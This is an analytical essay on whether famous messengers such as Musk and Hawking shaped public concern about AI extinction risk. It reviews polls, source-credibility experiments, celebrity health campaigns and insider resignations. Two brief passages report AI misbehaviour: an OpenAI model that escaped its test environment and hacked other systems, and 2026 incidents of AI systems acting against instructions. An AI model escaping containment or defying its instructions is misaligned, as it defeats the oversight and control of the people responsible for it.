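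Comparing the public with experts raises a similar problem, because their figures are close but measure different things. Twelve percent of the public expected an extremely bad outcome, while AI researchers in an earlier survey gave such outcomes an average probability of 9%.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Monmouth repeated its 2015 question about AI's threat to human existence. It found that 55% were worried, up 11 points, while 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in 2015 and 1987. The two polls are eight years apart, so the increase in worry could have come from Musk, ChatGPT or something else. But the increase is evidence against the idea that feuds and jokes had made the public take the danger less seriously by 2023.

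Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, combined surveys going back to 2018 with posts on X (formerly Twitter). They focused on privacy, cybersecurity and trust in the government's management of AI, so their results provide little evidence about attention to extinction risk.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans already supported regulating AI when Musk asked the governors for it in July 2017. In Morning Consult's poll three and a half months earlier, 71% favored national regulation and 67% favored international regulation. Support for national regulation was nearly the same among Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%). Musk's speech cannot have produced these figures, though his earlier warnings might have contributed to them.

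The support was also shallow. Only 37% strongly favored national regulation, and 48% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. Scherer, a lawyer who had written about regulating AI, called the support broad but not especially deep, and doubted that AI regulation would become a campaign issue soon. He thought a major book, documentary or news story could change that, as Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* had done for cars in the 1960s. Nader named models and defects even though he was not a car engineer, while Musk gave the governors nothing that specific to act on.

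In GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 82% of Americans agreed that AI and robots require careful management. In a 2017 European Commission survey, 88% of people in the European Union agreed with nearly the same statement. The statement is hard to object to, and even Zuckerberg had urged people to be careful, so agreeing with it does not show that someone wanted the regulator Musk called for.

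People still want rules for AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center study (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), found that experts were much more enthusiastic about AI than the public was, but that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation. One chapter of the study treats risk and regulation together, though a person can want stricter rules because of jobs or privacy without fearing extinction.

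### Why AI risk stayed a low priority

People can give a pollster an opinion on a subject they rarely think about. GovAI showed each respondent five of 15 global risks and asked how likely each was to happen within ten years and how bad it would be. Harm from AI ranked near the bottom on both measures, while natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather ranked high.

GovAI offers two explanations. Americans may not have seen AI as a serious global danger, or they may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. The second explanation is consistent with the 12% who feared an extremely bad outcome in the long run. But it is harder to reconcile with the same survey's median respondent, who gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Respondents who held both views would have to expect the harm to come some years after the machines.

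Several things besides Musk's feuds and Hawking's death could also explain the low priority. AI was hard to see in daily life, and most of GovAI's respondents did not think that Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations used it. Technology reporters had more immediate scandals to cover, above all the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from millions of Facebook users, which became news three days after Hawking died. No disaster had made the danger concrete. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a retired IBM executive, told Morning Consult that most people could not imagine such a thing in their lifetime and saw it through Hollywood films. Many AI researchers were also telling reporters that the danger was remote. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these factors from each other or from those of the feuds, because all of them applied to the same people at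 the same time and no pollster asked respondents why they gave the subject so little attention.

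## Experiments on whether the messenger matters

Unlike polls and article counts, experiments can isolate the effect of the messenger. If researchers attribute the same warning to different people and randomly assign readers to the versions, any difference between the groups comes from the name or from chance. Psychologists were running such tests by the mid-twentieth century, but hardly anyone has run one on AI risk.

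### One text, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, each with a named source at the end. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some booklets named J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as its source, and others named the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss also wrote two versions of every article, with nearly the same facts but opposite conclusions, and paired each source with both versions.

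The experiment measured students' opinions five days before the reading, right after it, and four weeks later. Right after the reading, net opinion change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Net change is the share of cases in which a student moved toward the article's conclusion minus the share in which one moved away. Students accepted less from distrusted sources even though they learned almost as much from them, answering 82% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 84% for trusted sources.

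Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources. Psychologists call the delayed gain a "sleeper effect".

If this applied to AI risk, both distrust of Musk and admiration for Hawking would matter less over time. But Hovland and Weiss warned that the fading may not occur when the issue itself reminds people of the speaker. By 2017, AI risk probably reminded many people of Musk. Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 review of later experiments also found that the sleeper effect was stronger when people learned that a source was unreliable after reading the message. News stories about Musk usually put his name in the headline, so readers saw it before the message.

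The Yale experiment was small, with 61 students present at all three sessions, and its results varied by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda*'s produced none, but on the future of movie theaters a gossip columnist produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine. The experiment also had no unsigned version, so the results can't show whether a good name helps or a bad one hurts.

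The students also had to read the articles. Outside a classroom, the main advantage of a famous name may be that it gets people to read the warning at all. The experiment therefore provides evidence about belief, but very little about whether a famous name draws attention to the warning.

### A Musk video and a Hawking clip

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, has tested real news items about AI. In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) describes its first study, which had 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Each group saw a different item. One was a YouTube video titled "I Tried To Warn You", billed as Musk's last warning, and another was a CNN clip titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race". The rest were a CNBC article about Hawking, a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie, articles from Salon, Vox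 and The Washington Post, and three Dutch newspaper articles.

Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. The observatory counted people as more aware if they added AI to the list or ranked it higher. By that measure, the weakest item raised awareness among 26% of participants and the strongest among 64%, with an average of 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

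The CNN clip did unusually well, while the Washington Post article did much worse than Salon's, which was about as long. In a comment on the summary, Geoffrey Miller suggested that the clip worked because people saw Hawking as a genius and, unlike Musk, as uncontroversial. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, replied that more than three quarters of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that the CNBC article, which was mostly about Hawking, had unremarkable results. The clip is therefore poor evidence for Hawking's influence, and the CNBC article is poor evidence against it because articles generally did less well than videos.

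The range from 26% to 64% is too wide to be chance alone, so some items worked better than others. But they differed in length, format, argument and outlet as well as in speaker. To test whether Musk himself made a difference, the observatory would have had to show one group his video and another group the same words from someone else.

Another weakness of a before-and-after design is that participants had just watched or read something about AI when they answered the extinction question again. Some may have named AI because it was fresh in their minds, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A control group given an item on another subject would have shown how much answers change without a message about AI, but it would not have separated the speaker's effect from that of the rest of the item.

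The groups were also too small to detect a modest messenger effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 50 people per group and awareness rising among about 40% of them, the results for two speakers would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points to reach that threshold. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,500 people per group.

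### Fox News and The Economist

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a follow-up with 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. It added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for the seven items.

| Item | Share who became more aware | Rise in average estimated probability of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
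| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with the AI critic Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

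The observatory suggested that reputable outlets are more effective. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The results for awareness and concern fit this explanation, but the probability estimates do not. Fox's video raised the average estimate about as much as The Economist did, and one of the two Time articles raised it nearly three times as much as the other. Yudkowsky's Time article called for shutting down advanced AI development, so the difference between the two could come from its argument, its tone or its author.

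The "godfather" in Fox's article was Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, who said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The article was still among the weakest items on all three measures, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a messenger's expertise decides how readers respond. Readers may have discounted Hinton because the article came from Fox, or his cautious phrase may have worried them less than Yudkowsky's demand.

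The gap in awareness between Fox and The Economist is 22 points, with a margin of error of about 19. Comparing the best and worst of seven items also tends to exaggerate the difference. The participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting survey takers. Peter Wildeford noted in a comment on the Otto summary that Prolific's participants are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative group might have trusted Fox more and responded differently.

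### Randomized tests of the messenger, 2024–2026

No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning about extinction when it is attributed to Musk, Hawking or an AI researcher. The closest experiments test warnings about other risks, compare types of speaker instead of named people, or change the text along with the author.

The best of these experiments is about AI and electricity. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could save energy and two described how much it uses, and each came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

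The content of the texts changed the rating a lot, but the messenger made almost no difference. Compared with the control group, positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and negative ones lowered it by 29. Texts from a scientist raised it by 20.4 points when positive and lowered it by 28.4 when negative, compared with 20.7 and 30.4 for texts from a journalist. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the preference for AI-enabled refrigerators, and with so many outcomes, that result could easily be due to chance.

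This is good evidence that a scientist's name adds little to a clear factual message about AI's energy use. It is weaker evidence about Musk. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both texts rested on the same authority, and neither messenger was famous or disliked. Hovland and Weiss found their effect with sources that almost everyone or almost no one trusted. Claims about extinction are also harder to check than claims about electricity use, so people may rely more on who is speaking.

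*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment in which 635 adults each viewed a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Half the participants saw a "visible" risk and half an "invisible" one, so each combination of source and risk type had only about 53 people. Zhang measured how credible people found the information, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science. The release contains the raw data but not the effect of each source. Even a large effect would apply to kinds of speaker, not to a particular celebrity.

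Other studies varied the text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that avoided existential risk. Russell summarized the case for concern, Joy wrote mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner described a vivid near future. If Russell's readers had become more worried than Joy's, his reputation and his subject would have explained the difference equally well. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether texts described AI in human terms but did not compare speakers. It also included a set of "Doomsday" articles to check that one reading session could change people's views.

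### Whom people say they trust

Surveys can at least show whom people would choose to listen to. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and international bodies were the most trusted, followed by researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

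In the poll, 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody. A trusted messenger may therefore matter least to the people who already agree with the warning. People mostly got their information on AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, which were not the sources they trusted most, so a celebrity can reach people who would trust a professor more but will never hear one.

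Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The difference came from doubts about AI scientists' prudence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which worked on the study, quotes Walter on public unease about AI's unintended consequences. This is compatible with Bryson Gillette's ranking, because people can trust university researchers more than the alternatives and still wish they were more careful. The public's unease may even help scientists who warn about AI, since they share it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

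Attitudes to AI scientists were less political than attitudes to climate scientists. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) similarly concluded from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI was not a polarized issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A highly partisan messenger such as Musk, whom most Democrats disliked by 2025, could polarize the issue.

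The only recent figures comparing Musk with other technology leaders on AI come from a 2026 CNBC poll, reported by TechSpot, in which Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted nine leaders to act responsibly on AI. Trust was low for all nine. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best at 35%, while Sam Altman got 31%, Musk 30% and Zuckerberg 29%. Young people thus trusted Musk and Zuckerberg almost equally, nine years after the two men's quarrel. But the question was about conduct, and someone may doubt that Musk will build AI responsibly and still believe him when he calls it dangerous.

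### What changing the message does

Researchers have tested what AI risk warnings say more thoroughly than who delivers them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and had to pick the most and least compelling, so they couldn't rate everything as important.

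Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. For jobs and children, describing a concrete risk worked better than appealing to consensus, which relies on other people's authority. This weakly suggests that the subject of a message matters more than who else believes it.

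A message can rank last and still have an effect or win agreement. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while 26% disagreed. Some who disagreed thought other threats were more imminent. People can accept a warning and still feel more strongly about their job. The ranking also measured what people said would move them to act, not whether they signed a petition. Three of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation or Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth works for a think tank, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that mobilize people.

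They attribute the poor result to several psychological habits, such as avoiding thoughts of death, but their test did not check those explanations. Their search data are more informative about messengers. US and international figures had signed open letters and given many interviews, yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, although few people who worry about extinction would type that exact phrase. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Identifiable victims seem to have prompted more curiosity about regulation than years of warnings from famous people.

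Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, though present harms remained the greater worry. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and had control groups, so unlike the Existential Risk Observatory, they can attribute the change to the content, but they did not vary the speaker.

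A longer presentation by a committed speaker can have a larger effect, at least on newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the talk. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

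That figure makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents gave the same answer both times. Only 89 of about 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors.

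Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin had put counterarguments to Soares on stage, and perhaps the experts found some of them convincing, but two people are too few to tell. The newcomers' response suggests that an hour of argument can persuade people as a famous messenger is supposed to. Repeating the hour with a different speaker would help show how much of the response was due to Soares.

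Campaigners have also looked for ways to make extinction easier to hear about. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most successful account began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and can't establish how much any message changes opinion. But the order fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding, because listeners reach the remote danger through ones they already care about. Musk used the opposite order in Providence in 2017, when no such incident had happened.

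### Celebrities in health and climate

Researchers have measured the effects of celebrities much better in medicine, where every test is recorded. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in The New York Times that she carried a BRCA1 gene mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, and that surgeons had removed both her breasts as a precaution. Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, used insurance claims to count BRCA tests among American women. The daily rate rose by about 59%, from 0.71 tests per 100,000 women in the 15 business days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 after it. There was no such rise in the same period of 2012. Testing stayed higher through the end of 2013, at about 21 tests a month per 100,000 women, compared with 16 from January to April.

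The share of tested women who then had a mastectomy fell, which suggests that many of the additional women tested had a lower risk. Jolie drew a lot of attention to the test, but not necessarily among the women who needed it most.

The television presenter Katie Couric, whose husband had died of colon cancer, had a colonoscopy on air in March 2000. Cram and colleagues (2003), in *The impact of a celebrity promotional campaign on the use of colon cancer screening*, followed about 400 American doctors. They found that the average number of colonoscopies per doctor rose from 15.0 to 18.1 a month and the increase lasted nine months.

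Leonardo DiCaprio's speech about climate change at the Academy Awards in February 2016 is a closer parallel to Musk and Hawking. *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas and colleagues, 2016) found that tweets about climate change were 636% above the expected number that day. Google searches for the phrase rose by 261% and stayed elevated for four more days. The jump was far larger than Jolie's or Couric's, but a search takes much less effort than a medical test, and the interest lasted less than a week.

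None of these studies assigned the celebrity at random, but they are more convincing than the observatory's before-and-after figures because they compare a sudden change with earlier trends or with another year. The effects in the medical cases probably lasted longer because people had something specific to do, such as asking a doctor for a test after reading Jolie's article. People who heard Hawking's warning could do very little. Jolie and Couric also spoke from experience of the disease, so people could believe them without considering them medical experts.

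DiCaprio's speech suggests that a single celebrity warning about a danger to everyone would produce a large burst of interest that lasts for days, like the temporary peak in searches about Hawking's disease. Musk repeated his warning for years, and repeated bursts could add up. But the climate study measured only attention, so it does not show whether anyone who looked up climate change became more worried about it.

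### Content creators

By 2026, groups that warn about AI were looking beyond traditional celebrities to online influencers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. The Future of Life Institute has a program to fund people who make digital content about AI. These creators may have a smaller audience than Musk, but one that follows them closely. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s onward in which people took political cues mainly from opinion leaders in their own communities. A popular YouTuber may have a similar role for regular viewers.

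If viewers learn that an advocacy group paid for a video, they may suspect the creator's motives, which is often why people distrust a source. Hawking never had this problem. The Existential Risk Observatory's participants considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, even though videos affected them more than articles did. To test the effect of disclosing the payment, an experiment could show everyone the same video and tell only half of them about it.

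Advocates can also recruit messengers from opposite political camps. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". If people accept a warning more readily from their own side, such a group could persuade more people than any one of its members. But the AI policy declaration that all four had endorsed was about keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, so their agreement does not show that they all fear extinction.

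### Insiders who resign

Jacob Coxon was not famous when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged afterward. Coxon's warning resembled Musk's, but he had worked at two leading AI laboratories and was giving up his job.

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, which would have helped him, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. People apparently trust a speaker more when the speaker argues against self-interest.

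By this standard Coxon had an advantage over Musk, whose own AI company could benefit if its rivals slowed down, and over Hawking, who had little to gain or lose from his warnings. Coxon could also claim direct knowledge of the technology, which Hawking could not. Coxon's resignation suggested that he was sincere, but it did not prove him right. Other people with the same knowledge stayed at Anthropic, some presumably because they thought they could make AI safer from inside.

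An insider's resignation may also attract attention because it is a specific event and involves an accusation against a company, whereas a celebrity's repeated warnings become old news. In 2017, for example, ZDNet described Hawking's speech as "familiar." But an insider can resign from a job only once, so Coxon could not keep producing news as Musk did. Reporters may also tire of resignations if they become common.

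It is hard to tell how much of the September surge was due to Coxon. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, Altman and Musk endorsed it, and Trump attacked it. Awareness was also already rising. The Existential Risk Observatory has asked about 300 Americans at a time to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. By August 2026, before Coxon resigned, it was 34%.

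The observatory guesses that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily publicized incidents in which AI systems acted against instructions. It calls its method rough, and its participants are not representative of the country, but a rise of ten points in eight months is unlikely to be chance. The rise suggests that events had already made the public more receptive before Coxon spoke, an advantage Musk and Hawking did not have in 2014. To separate Coxon's effect from that of events, researchers could give people the same warning from an unnamed AI researcher, telling some that the researcher had just resigned over it and others that the researcher still worked at the company.
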